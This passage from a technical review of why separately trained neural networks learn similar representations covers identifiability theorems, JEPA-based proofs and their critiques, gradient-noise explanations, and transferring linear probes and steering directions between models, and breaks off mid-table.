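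Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same distinction in a study of heads that attend to the previous token, using several seeds of Pythia at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In larger models, these heads developed earlier and faster and ended up attending more strongly to the previous token. So the time at which a head appears may be more predictable than its location in the network.

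Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared whole networks without deciding in advance what each head should do. Their models had two layers and 16 attention heads. For each head, they made small random changes to its weights, favouring changes that kept the loss low, and measured how the overall loss and the loss on a particular token varied together. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context. They mapped the tokens so that those with similar numbers lie close together.

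The maps from four seeds looked much alike. Word endings, numbers, spaces and repeated phrases tended to occupy the same regions in each, and the maps developed in similar ways during training, with some differences. This is compatible with Rivière and Trott's results, because renumbering the heads wouldn't change the distances the map is based on. Two networks could group tokens in the same way while using different heads to do so.

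The agreement may also be less detailed than it looks. In the most closely examined model, a single direction explained 95% of the variation among tokens at the end of training. That direction mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole make a token more or less likely. If the other seeds are similar, this simple property could account for much of the maps' common shape.

### What could extra assumptions add?

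An invertible linear map between two layers doesn't tell us which directions are features, but sparsity might. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, and at most one feature is active at a time. The activations then lie on two lines through the origin. In a linearly equivalent network they also lie on two lines, though the angle between the lines may differ. We can find the lines in each network separately and match them. Like ICA, this method fails if the activations have no distinctive axes, for example because both features are always active in normally distributed amounts.

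The idea can also work when there are more features than dimensions, since three features that are never active together form three lines in a plane. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every animal with feathers in the data also has a beak, a single "bird" feature reconstructs the activations as well as separate features for feathers and beaks.

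Another obstacle is that sparse autoencoders usually measure reconstruction error by squared distance, and the older type also penalises the size of the feature activations. Rotating a layer changes neither quantity, but stretching it changes both, so the best features could differ between two layers that are linearly equivalent. A further obstacle is that training may not find the best sparse description, even if it is unique. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders did not learn the same features from identical activations, where no linear map was needed.

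The symmetry of a task can help predict which circuits a network will learn. Jeong and colleagues used it to work out in advance which part of the input space a network trained on S₅ should use. Relabelling the shuffles consistently doesn't change the task, so they required this subspace to respect the same symmetry. They proved that only subspaces built from complete matrix families do. The network must also tell all 120 shuffles apart, which it can't do with the sign family alone. The smallest subspaces that meet both requirements have 16 of the 120 dimensions, and there are exactly two, one for each 4 × 4 family.

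By the end of a typical run of ordinary training, about 90% of the squared size of the network's input vectors lay in one of the two subspaces, compared with 13% for random vectors. When Jeong and colleagues confined a network to such a subspace from the start, it generalised after 150 training steps instead of 64,050.

Symmetry therefore predicts the family of solutions, but it gives no reason to favour either of the last two. Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one much more often than the other. The more common one performs worse for a given size of weights, so a simple preference for small weights doesn't explain the difference either.

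## Can the theory cover different architectures, objectives and modalities?

Most of the networks compared so far learned the same task from the same kind of data. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also predicts convergence between networks with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of input, such as images and text. The linear theorem covers differences in architecture, but it covers differences in objective only in special cases, and it applies to different kinds of input only with a further premise about the world.

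### Different architectures with the same outputs

The linear theorem can apply to two models with different architectures. If a transformer and a recurrent network (which reads a text one token at a time, updating a running summary) make the same predictions and both satisfy the diversity condition, their last embeddings are linearly related.

The theorem leaves open whether two architectures would come to make the same predictions. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* (2025) argues that they would, given enough data. It treats training as Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior distribution over a network's weights and updates it with each example. Suppose one setting of the weights gives the correct answers an average log-probability 0.01 higher than another setting does. After 10,000 examples, the data favour the first setting by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³.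 The updated distribution therefore concentrates on the weights that best approximate the true probabilities. If both architectures can express those probabilities, they end up computing the same function.

The argument depends on the networks' capacity. The same paper proves, in a "disunion theorem", that models which differ in how well they can approximate the truth learn different representations, and that the separation grows exponentially with the amount of data. More data therefore makes two networks' representations more similar only if both networks are large enough.

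It also needs a unique best function. The three cow-and-camel networks fit their training photographs equally well, so no amount of such data would distinguish them, and the choice between them would depend on the prior. Concentration is also slow when two functions have nearly the same loss. If one of the two five-label models with unrelated embeddings were true, more than 20,000 examples would be needed to favour it over the other by even a factor of e.

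Finally, real training follows one path down the loss surface and doesn't sample from a Bayesian distribution. Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang have a proof that covers the training process, but only for deep networks without nonlinearities. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the representations become similar because of an entropic force like the one that drives physical systems towards equilibrium. This is an alternative to the identifiability explanation.

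### Different objectives

Even when two objectives each have a unique best representation, the two representations may have nothing in common. Suppose each photograph in a dataset shows a cow or a camel on grass or sand, with animal and background paired at random. One network learns to name the animal and another the background. The first network's best one-dimensional embedding depends only on the animal's shape and the second's only on the scenery, so the CCA score between them is zero.

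A third network that names both properties must represent both, so a linear map can recover each of the other two networks' embeddings from its embedding, but no linear map can recover its embedding from either of theirs. Agreement between networks trained on different objectives therefore depends on how much of the same information those objectives require.

An image classifier and a language model have different inputs and outputs, so we can't compare their predictions. The theory therefore needs some other reason why two separately trained networks would represent an image and its caption similarly.

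### The mutual-information argument

Huh and colleagues provide such a reason for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Every modality records these events one-to-one, so each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either.

The networks in this world are contrastive learners. Each sees pairs of observations and has to tell positive pairs, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which someone drew independently. It turns each observation into a vector and uses the inner product of the two vectors as its score. Apart from a constant, the best possible score for observations a and b is their pointwise mutual information:

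PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose a beach and the sea each make up 10% of observations. If observations were paired at random, 1% of pairs would be a beach followed by the sea. If 4% of positive pairs are, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39.

Replacing every event with its image, or with its caption, relabels the events without changing any probability. The vision and language networks therefore have the same target for every pair of events, and their inner products are equal up to an additive constant. Subtracting each network's mean vector removes this constant. The two representations can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their CKA would be exactly 1.

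This is stronger than premise 3, which allows any invertible linear map. A classifier can compensate for stretching its embeddings by shrinking its unembeddings, but this learner applies the same function to both members of a pair, so any stretch would change the scores.

Some tables of mutual information can't be written as tables of inner products, so Huh and colleagues add a smoothness condition. The version they prove is so strict that different events can never occur together more often than chance, which rules out pairs such as the beach and the sea. In a world of 1,000 equally common events, where half of an event's neighbours are repeats of itself, the ratios P(a, b)/(P(a) P(b)) for pairs of different events could differ by only about 0.7%. Huh and colleagues present this as one sufficient condition, and weaker ones may exist.

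The match between modalities doesn't really depend on the inner products being equal to the mutual information, though. Suppose every pair of events sometimes occurs together and the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are events. The loss is then strictly convex in the table of inner products, so only one table minimizes it. Both networks solve the same problem, so they reach the same table. With fewer dimensions, the best table may not be unique.

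Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computed the mutual information, and used it to place the colours in three dimensions. They made a second layout from the distances between a language model's embeddings of sentences such as "The color red." The two layouts roughly matched each other and a standard map of how people perceive colour. This supports the claim that co-occurrence carries similar information in images and text. But the test covered only 20 colours, and the image layout came directly from pixel counts, without a trained vision network.

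### Is an image a one-to-one view of its caption?

The one-to-one premise fails for images and captions because the caption "a dog runs on the beach" fits thousands of photographs, and different people will describe the same photograph differently.

Suppose the events include a red ball and a blue ball, and the captions say only "a ball". Red things tend to occur near other red things, so the vision network's inner products distinguish the two balls. The language network receives the same caption for both, so it must give them the same vector. More training or a larger network couldn't recover the colour, because the captions don't contain it.

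Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text can't always convey the same information. No description may convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture easily expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which the information that two inputs share limits how closely their representations can align. To test this, they had a language model summarise very detailed descriptions of photographs at various lengths. Longer summaries aligned better with the vision models. The hypothesis predicts this result, but it could also arise because longer summaries help a language model recognise the broad subject.

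Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Platonic Reasoning*, make the cap exact. They fix one network, such as a vision model, and call it the anchor. They standardise every representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, a step known as whitening. For each caption, they take the average of the anchor's vectors over all the images that the caption could describe. No text network can align with anything in the anchor beyond this average. If both networks have k dimensions, the squared distance between their representations after the best rotation is at least

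2k(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the mean of the k highest correlations that any functions of the caption can reach with the anchor. For example, suppose an anchor has two coordinates, one for shape and one for colour, and captions always give the shape but never the colour. Then ρ is ½ and the squared distance is at least 2, where 0 would be perfect agreement and 4 would be no relation.

The bound explains why agreement between images and text is partial, and it fits the large gaps in fine detail that Koepke and colleagues found. But it is only an upper limit on agreement, so we need a separate argument to show that two networks come near it.

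### A theorem for joint-embedding networks

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) offers such an argument. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, such as two crops of one photograph. One part of its loss pulls the representations of a pair together, and the other prevents collapse, in which the network gives every input the same vector.

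The theorem assumes the following:

- The world has finitely many states, and each modality shows every state one-to-one.
- The positive pairs in every modality connect the same states, equally often.
- Training reaches the exact optimum for unlimited data.
- The optimum is unique up to a rotation or reflection.

Under these assumptions, JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation of the world's states, up to a rotation or reflection. To prove this, we can rewrite each encoder as a function of the state, because each modality maps states to observations one-to-one. The training problem is then the same for every modality, and so are its solutions.

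This resembles the mutual-information argument, and most of the effort goes into proving the last assumption. Balestriero and LeCun prove that assumption for JEPAs that minimise the squared distance within pairs subject to whitening. If a coordinate's values in the two members of a pair have correlation μ, the coordinate adds 2(1 − μ) to this loss. The best k-dimensional representation therefore consists of the k mutually uncorrelated features with the highest correlations between members of a pair. It is unique up to rotation if the k-th feature's correlation is strictly higher than the next one's, a difference they call a spectral gap.

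Suppose there are four equally common states, which combine two places (indoors or outdoors) with two times (day or night). Besides place and time, there is one more independent feature, which is 1 for outdoors by day or indoors by night and −1 otherwise. The table gives the correlations for three kinds of positive pair:

| Feature | Place persists in 95% of pairs, time in 75% | Both persist in 95% | Both members show the same state |
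|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Combination | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1 |

In the first case, a one-dimensional JEPA learns the place, whether it is trained on images or captions. In the second, learning the place and learning the time are both optimal, so an image network could learn the place while a text network learns the time. Their representations would then be unrelated.

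The theorem's conclusion involves a rotation partly because the representations are whitened. An invertible linear map between two whitened representations must be a rotation or reflection, because any stretching would change the variances. Ordinary language models' representations aren't whitened, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a rotation between them.

Balestriero and LeCun also bound the disagreement when the positive pairs of two modalities connect states differently. The bound is inversely proportional to the spectral gap. In the first case above, a two-dimensional JEPA has a gap of 0.05, so the bound becomes uninformative once the two modalities' patterns of connection differ by more than about 0.025 (in spectral norm).

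### Why would next-token prediction align less well?

Real observations also contain details that the other modality lacks, such as the lighting of a photograph or the wording of a caption, which Balestriero and LeCun call nuisance. In their terms, good views are two separate observations of the world, such as two captions of one scene, and bad views are two altered copies of one observation, such as two crops of one photograph. Two crops share their lighting. If the lighting persists more strongly across the crops than the k-th feature of the scene does, the JEPA uses a dimension to encode it. Each such dimension adds at least 2 to the squared distance between the JEPA and any network in another modality.

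Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA. The positive pair is a context and its next token, the unembedding serves as the second encoder, and the softmax's log Z(x) term prevents collapse. They also recover premise 3 for the context's embedding. A text and its continuation count as bad views because they share an author and a style. Balestriero and LeCun describe the step from bad views to poor alignment as a heuristic, because their theorem about nuisance assumes a single encoder.

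A good next-token predictor can't discard the wording. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, built a small task in which the next token depended partly on the scene and more strongly on the wording. A whitened JEPA encoded almost nothing about the wording. A simple readout from its representation had a loss of 0.674 per token, compared with 0.387 for a network trained on next-token prediction and 0.693 for guessing. Information that is a nuisance for alignment can therefore be essential for prediction, which is a good reason to expect that language models won't converge fully with vision models.

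Balestriero and LeCun tested the ranking by training text encoders of the same size on captions of 29,000 photographs. They then measured how much each encoder's nearest neighbours overlapped with those of a separately trained image JEPA. The overlap was 0.062 for training on good views, 0.047 for bad views and 0.042 for next-token prediction, against 0.010 by chance. On the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used, a good-view encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images, scored 0.184 when compared with the vision model DINOv2. The best ordinary language model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154.

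The second comparison is less well controlled than the first. Two of the three texts for each web image came from an image captioner, so they carried information from a system trained on images and text together. In smaller runs without the captioner, good views scored 0.060 instead of 0.107. Grouping captions by photograph also gives the text network information that ordinary text doesn't contain about which descriptions belong to the same image.

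These networks also differ by much more than a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun compared the 32 leading directions of each text encoder trained on the photographs' captions with those of DINOv2. After the best rotation, the squared distance was 33.5 for good views and 40.3 for next-token prediction, where 0 means perfect agreement and 64 means none. The guaranteed minimum due to nuisance was 12.6 for good views, so most of the disagreement left after rotation had other causes.

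### Is the optimum really unique?

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, by Xin Li, criticizes the result in the last column of the table above. Balestriero and LeCun describe good views as two observations of one scene. In their one-to-one model, such observations show the same state, so every feature has the same value in both. The loss is then zero for every whitened function of the state, and the spectral gap disappears.

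Li counts how many solutions this leaves. With 60 states, the functions with mean zero form a 59-dimensional space. Choosing eight uncorrelated functions of variance 1 takes 8 × 59 numbers, subject to 36 constraints, so the optimal representations form a 436-dimensional set, whereas the rotations of any one of them form a set of only 28 dimensions. Two optimal networks need not resemble each other, because all eight functions in one can be uncorrelated with all eight in the other. The squared distance between them is then 16, the maximum, after any rotation. The solution is unique up to rotation only in the trivial case where the representation has 59 dimensions and can express every mean-zero function.

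The theorem remains valid. Its formal statement also allows positive pairs that connect different states, as in the first column of the table, in which case the optimum can be unique. But nobody has shown that the pairs in the experiments have this property, and captions violate the theorem's one-to-one premise. On either reading, the theorem doesn't establish the agreement seen in the experiments.

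Dropping the one-to-one premise can restore uniqueness. Li proves that when observations are incomplete, same-state pairs can again single out the features that persist best. But those features may differ between modalities. For example, two captions of one scene might agree closely about the place but rarely mention the time, while two photographs might reveal the time more reliably than the place. If each network had only one dimension, the text network would learn the place and the image network the time, so their representations would be unrelated even though each optimum was unique.

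The lower bound on the distance due to nuisance, one of the main results, survives Li's criticism even without a spectral gap. It can show that bad views hurt alignment, but not that good views produce it, because the bound is zero for the two unrelated networks in Li's construction. Li also accepts the measured ranking of good and bad views as evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

Xu raises a different objection, which applies even when the pairs leave a spectral gap. The JEPAs in the experiments used a softer penalty than whitening, one that pushes the distribution of the representations towards a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun assumed uniqueness for this penalty without proving it. Xu's simplest case has two scenes with two observations each. A network that ignores nuisance can produce only two values, which fit a bell curve badly. Giving the observations of a scene different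 values improves the fit more than it worsens the prediction. Every optimum does this for at least one scene, and some optima differ by more than a change of sign.

Xu proves a similar result for 512 dimensions with exact whitening, but the proof guarantees only a small effect, with nuisance making up at least 0.015% of the variance. Two of the 513 scenes in that world account for half of the observations. With many equally common scenes, a network could come closer to a bell curve without using nuisance, so the incentive to use nuisance may be weaker in real data.

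### How did the theory change in response?

*Platonic Reasoning*, from late November 2026, comes closest to a reply. Balestriero and LeCun now state the limiting case themselves. Pairs that preserve the state exactly contain no shared nuisance, but they leave no gap, so nothing determines which functions of the state the JEPA learns. They propose using pairs that connect different states instead. A language model makes these pairs by taking a caption and writing a new description of the imagined scene behind it, filling in details that the caption left open.

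For every anchor, there are provably pairs of texts from which a JEPA learns a representation that reaches the upper limit on alignment. The proof constructs these pairs from matched images and captions, so it doesn't show how to find them from text alone. In practice, the method is to train a small JEPA for each of several prompts and keep the one that aligns best with the anchor on a few hundred matched examples. A 109-million-parameter text network trained this way on Wikipedia aligned better with DINOv2 than language models with up to 284 billion parameters did.

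This fixes the mathematical problem but addresses a different question. The Platonic hypothesis is about networks that converge without being trained to match, whereas here the researchers choose the training pairs to make the text network match a particular vision network. The result shows that text contains enough information for a close match, but it can't explain why ordinary language models match vision models as well as they do.

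### Which agreement between modalities has a theorem behind it?

The best-known observation, the overlap of up to 0.16 between ordinary language models and vision models such as DINOv2, doesn't meet the conditions of any of these theorems. The captions aren't one-to-one views of the images. The language models predict tokens, DINOv2 learns from crops, and neither objective makes them connect the same states of the world. Even if each network had reached a unique optimum, the two optima could differ.

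JEPAs trained on several observations of each scene in both modalities come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. In their October paper, Balestriero and LeCun trained such networks on 7,000 video clips, using different frames of a clip as image pairs and different captions as text pairs. The overlap between the image and text networks was 0.067, compared with 0.039 when both learned from altered copies of a single frame or caption. DINOv2 agreed more with the image network trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on separate frames (0.132). Both results fit the idea that networks agree when their training pairs connect the same things. But the results only support a ranking of which networks agree more, while the proven theorem predicts perfect agreement up to a rotation, and no pair of these networks comes near that.

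Identifiability theory currently explains why models of different modalities can agree and what limits their agreement. Explaining the agreement that researchers measure between ordinary vision and language models still requires a theorem with weaker premises or a different theory.

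## What else could make networks converge?

Identifiability theory describes which optimal networks are equivalent, but doesn't predict which of them training will reach. Real networks often learn representations that are more similar than the theory implies, so something in the data, the architecture or the learning rule must favor some of the equivalent networks over others.

### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

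Huh and colleagues proposed three pressures towards convergence, the first of which is the number of tasks a network performs. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Language modelling involves many tasks, since predicting the next word may take arithmetic in one text and geography in another. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues from a theorem that task diversity is the key factor, provided the tasks together span the space of the underlying data. Convergence could then occur even when energy is limited, whereas Huh and colleagues thought energy limits might make the representations of specialised systems diverge.

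Much of this restates the diversity condition. Each new task adds outputs, and their unembeddings constrain more directions of the last layer. But however many tasks there are, you can still insert a matrix and its inverse between two linear layers without changing the outputs.

The second pressure is capacity. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution and to reach it in training. This assumes that there is a best representation, so it supports premises 1 and 2 rather than competing with them.

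The third pressure is simplicity. Deep networks tend towards simple fits, even though a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with network size. It may come from explicit penalties such as weight decay or from training itself. Unlike the other two pressures, a preference for simplicity could favour one network over another when both make the same predictions. But the result depends on how simplicity is defined, because different preferences can lead to different hidden layers, as Braun and colleagues found for weight decay and weight noise.

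Huh and colleagues also mention that some convergence may reflect researchers' preferences. Researchers often want systems that resemble human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware.

### Do shared data and shared tasks make networks alike?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested two possible causes while holding the architecture fixed. They trained pairs of small image classifiers, image autoencoders and language models, and varied the fraction of training examples that the two models in each pair shared. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly all cases, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data.

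Under the identifiability argument, overlap between training samples shouldn't affect how similar two networks' representations are, because two large samples from one distribution have the same best predictor even if they share no examples. Overlap did make the representations more similar, which suggests that these networks also learned chance patterns in their particular samples, and that networks sharing a sample learned the same patterns.

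Li and colleagues varied the task without changing the images. They built a dataset of pictures that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. In one condition, one network named the shape and the other named the digit. In another, each network named two attributes, with one in common. In the last, both named all three. CKA again rose with the overlap, but so did the number of classes, from 8 or 10 to 800, and more classes can constrain more of the final representation. The result therefore fits the diversity condition and the multitask hypothesis equally well.

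Li and colleagues didn't vary the architecture or the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and either could contribute to the similarity. Language models with the same tokeniser have the same possible outputs and receive each text split into the same tokens. Untrained networks with the same architecture can already resemble each other.

### Does the similarity come from linear structure in the data?

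Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, look for the common cause in the inputs. They assume that each object has a few attributes out of a very large set, such as "animal", "striped" and "outdoors". A network then represents the object x roughly as a sum over its attributes:

f(x) = Σ mᵢ(x) aᵢ + noise

The object alone determines which attributes appear in the sum. The vectors aᵢ and the strengths mᵢ(x) also depend on the network.

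If the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, the inner product of two objects depends mostly on the attributes they share. Suppose every object has four attributes, each with strength ½. Two objects that share three attributes have an inner product of about 0.75, and two that share one have about 0.25. These inner products are about the same in every such network, even if the networks use completely different vectors. When the strengths vary between networks, these values change, but objects that share many attributes stay close together. That would explain why Gröger and colleagues found agreement about neighbours but not about distances.

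To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from vision, language and combined models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original vectors, especially between modalities. Subtracting each model's mean vector also raised the overlap for every pair. The researchers had discarded features active on more than 10% of inputs, so part of the gain from sparse features may likewise come from removing what most inputs have in common.

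They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones. As words got rarer, the overlap fell roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Sampling error is proportional to 1/√f, so a word that occurs four times as often has half the error. The trend held among words that form a single token in every model, and among words of a single part of speech.

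This account assumes that networks represent attributes linearly but doesn't explain why they do. Marconato and colleagues' all-or-none result doesn't explain it either. The sparse features also depend partly on the autoencoder's seed, so they may not be the true attributes.

### How can gradient noise select one solution?

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) find a cause of convergence that lies entirely in training. They study a chain of trainable linear layers between two fixed matrices, which represent the rest of a larger network. The correct output is a linear function of the input plus random noise. The two networks they compare can differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and one can receive a stretched or rotated version of the other's inputs.

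Most optimal networks of this kind don't have matching hidden layers, again because we can insert a matrix and its inverse. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't treat all these optima alike, because it moves in steps of finite size, each based on a few random examples. To a first approximation, this is the same as moving smoothly downhill on

loss + c · η · (average squared size of the gradient)

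where η is the learning rate and c is a constant. The second term stays positive at the optimum because noise in the labels keeps pushing the weights around. Ziyin and Chuang call the resulting push towards smaller gradients an entropic force, by analogy with physics. If the labels had no noise, the term would be zero at every optimum and would select nothing.

The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the error signal passed back to it. If we scale up a hidden layer's activations and shrink the weights after it to compensate, the gradient for those weights grows and the gradient for the weights before it shrinks. The sum of the two gradients' squared sizes is smallest at one particular scale.

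For example, suppose the correct output is two uncorrelated numbers (x₁, x₂) with variance 1, plus equal noise on each. Network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (x₁, 4x₂). Both have two layers and no fixed matrices. Apart from a rotation, their hidden layers are:

| What selects the optimum | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradients (SGD) | (x₁, x₂) | 1.7 · (x₁, x₂) | 1 |
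| Small weights (weight decay) | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 2x₂) | 0.86 |
| Neither (infinitely small steps) | depends on initial weights | depends on initial weights | varies |

Ziyin and Chuang prove the general result that when the gradient term selects among the optima, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale.

Weight decay prevents a match here only because the networks receive different versions of the input. If both received (x₁, x₂), weight decay would also give them the same hidden layer, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' results for linear autoencoders. The match also fails if the labels are stretched instead of the inputs, if one input contains information that the other lacks, or if training stops at a worse solution. It can fail when the loss curves so sharply around the matching solution that SGD overshoots it.

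Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, tested the theory on pairs of six-layer networks that received differently transformed images of handwritten digits. Every layer of one network came to match every layer of the other, both in linear networks and in networks with a smooth nonlinearity. Two vision transformers of different sizes also had clearly similar layers, but both were trained on ImageNet, so shared data could also explain their similarity.

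The proof identifies the minima of the modified loss but doesn't show that SGD reaches them. It also implies that all the hidden layers are the same, which is more similarity than real networks have. In trained image classifiers, corresponding layers resemble each other more than other pairs do. Bangachev and colleagues object that a network whose hidden layers are all the same is equivalent to one with a single layer. The theorem also doesn't cover weight decay or Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, and developers often train language models with both.

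Ziyin and Chuang conclude that none of the three pressures operates in their model, because all the optimal networks compute the same function. But if simplicity includes having small gradients, their mechanism is itself a simplicity bias. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues give as an example of such a bias, leads to different hidden layers.

### Can two networks draw the same picture in different ways?

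In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two very different ways of producing a network. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, so one picture shows everything a network does. We can also draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked from a set of 15 and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations. This open-ended search had no target, but one line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave a layered version of the skull network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

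In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network's hidden layers are irregular and show no symmetry before the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while in the trained network it distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. They found the same contrast for two other pictures.

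A different choice of coordinates could make an orderly network look disorderly. The disorder remained in the principal components of the activations, and also when the weights were changed in random directions. These checks make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, although neither involved fitting a linear map from one network to the other.

Premise 3 allows all of this. The output has only three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness), so matching it constrains at most three directions of the last hidden layer. The study does show that the training procedure can determine how a network computes a function, even when networks trained differently give the same output for every input.

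It is less clear which part of the procedure matters. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order in which features appeared, because symmetry arose in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, and later networks inherited it. But the evolutionary algorithm also added neurons gradually, and people may prefer symmetrical pictures, so either could matter too. A 2011 experiment suggests that having no target matters more than using evolution, because the same algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a given picture. Kumar and colleagues' study also does not show whether gradient descent makes networks alike, since two gradient-trained skull networks might be disorganised in similar ways.

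Training on a single skull does little to make a network learn symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on a great many skulls might change this. Their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, whereas GPT-4 got both right. GPT-4's correct answers could come from a single procedure for adding or from several separate ones.

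Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that the internal difference affects how much a network forgets. They repeatedly trained each skull network to open and close the skull's mouth, using only pixels from one part of the picture. After 30 cycles the evolved network still drew the rest of the skull well, while the gradient-trained one had corrupted it. The advantage disappeared when the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side. The more spare neurons were added to the evolved networks, the more they forgot. Lehman and Stanley think that training turned the spare neurons into new, disorganised features. Making a network wider may therefore not make its hidden layers better organised.

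### What would distinguish the explanations?

Smaller changes to the learning rule can matter too. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) analyses a simple model in which Muon, a newer optimiser, reaches the same loss as Adam with a representation that spreads over more directions. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), small transformers trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW apparently missed the structure that related subtasks share. SGD also missed it when cross-entropy replaced squared error. Neither result contradicts premise 3, because equal loss doesn't mean equal predictions. Simon and colleagues say it is an open problem why some optimisers work better than others, so it is hard to predict how a new one will affect similarity.

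The table lists each account's prediction for five interventions. "Tested" means that at least one experiment, usually in small networks, bears directly on the prediction, whether or not the prediction held.

| Intervention | Identifiability | The three pressures | Gradient noise | Linear structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the optimiser | Last layers stay linearly related if predictions stay equal (untested) | Less alike if the optimisers favour different kinds of simplicity (untested) | Less alike with weight decay or infinitely small steps (partly tested) | Same attributes, but different vectors and strengths (untested) |
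| Widen the network | More alike if the logits get closer (tested) | More alike (tested) | No change once the layers are wide enough (untested) | More alike, because attribute vectors interfere less (partly tested) |
| Change the data, keep the architecture | No change from a new large sample, but change if the best predictor changes (partly tested) | More alike with more shared tasks (tested) | No change from stretching inputs (tested), but change from stretching labels (untested) | More alike for common things than for rare ones (tested) |
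| Match the logits | Last layers become linearly related (tested) | No definite prediction | Nothing aligns the hidden layers if the targets have no noise (untested) | No definite prediction |
| Look at intermediate layers | No guarantee without further assumptions (tested) | Alike if one solution is clearly simplest (untested) | Every hidden layer matches every other (tested) | Alike wherever attributes are linear (partly tested) |

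Widening networks has the most evidence behind it, but it does little to distinguish between the explanations because its three effects could occur together. Nielsen and colleagues' wider classifiers made predictions that were closer to each other, Bangachev and colleagues found that attribute vectors interfere less in wider models, and width also raises the CKA expected by chance.

### Where do identifiability and training bias compete?

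The two explanations complement each other at the last layer. Identifiability explains why networks with similar logits have linearly related embeddings, while a bias in training could explain why separate runs reach similar logits and why the linear map between their embeddings stretches them so little.

The explanations differ on the intermediate layers and on directions of the last layer that don't affect the output. The uniqueness of the best predictor barely constrains either, so similarity there is evidence for training bias, shared data or architecture. The skull networks show how much representations can differ when the training procedure changes.

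Distillation could separate the causes. Researchers could train students to match one teacher's logits, using several optimisers and more than one student for each. Identifiability theory predicts that all the students' last layers will be linearly related if the match is close enough. If the intermediate layers agree only between students with the same optimiser, the optimiser's bias is the likely cause. The gradient-noise account predicts that adding random noise to the teacher's logits will make the students' hidden layers more alike, although the noise contains no information about the task.

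## Can probes and steering directions be carried from one model to another?

Researchers use linear probes to detect concepts in a model's representations, such as whether a statement is true. They also add vectors called steering directions to the representations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse fewer requests. Finding a probe or steering direction usually takes labelled examples, and researchers normally repeat the work for each new model. They shouldn't have to if the two models' representations match up to an invertible linear map. The all-or-none result guarantees that a suitable probe exists in the second model, and researchers can calculate it from the map.

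### How does each vector transform?

Suppose the embeddings of two networks satisfy f(x) = A f′(x). A probe for network 1 is a vector w, and its score for an input is w·f(x). Substituting for f(x) gives

w·f(x) = w·A f′(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x)

So the probe Aᵀw gives every input the same score in network 2. For a steering direction v, we add v to the embedding:

f(x) + v = A (f′(x) + A⁻¹v)

Adding A⁻¹v in network 2 therefore has the same effect as adding v in network 1. To move a vector from network 1 to network 2, we multiply it by Aᵀ if it is a probe and by A⁻¹ if it is a steering direction, so a vector used as both in network 1 can become two different vectors in network 2.

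For example, let A double the first coordinate and leave the second alone, and let the vector (1, 1) serve as both the probe and the steering direction in network 1:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
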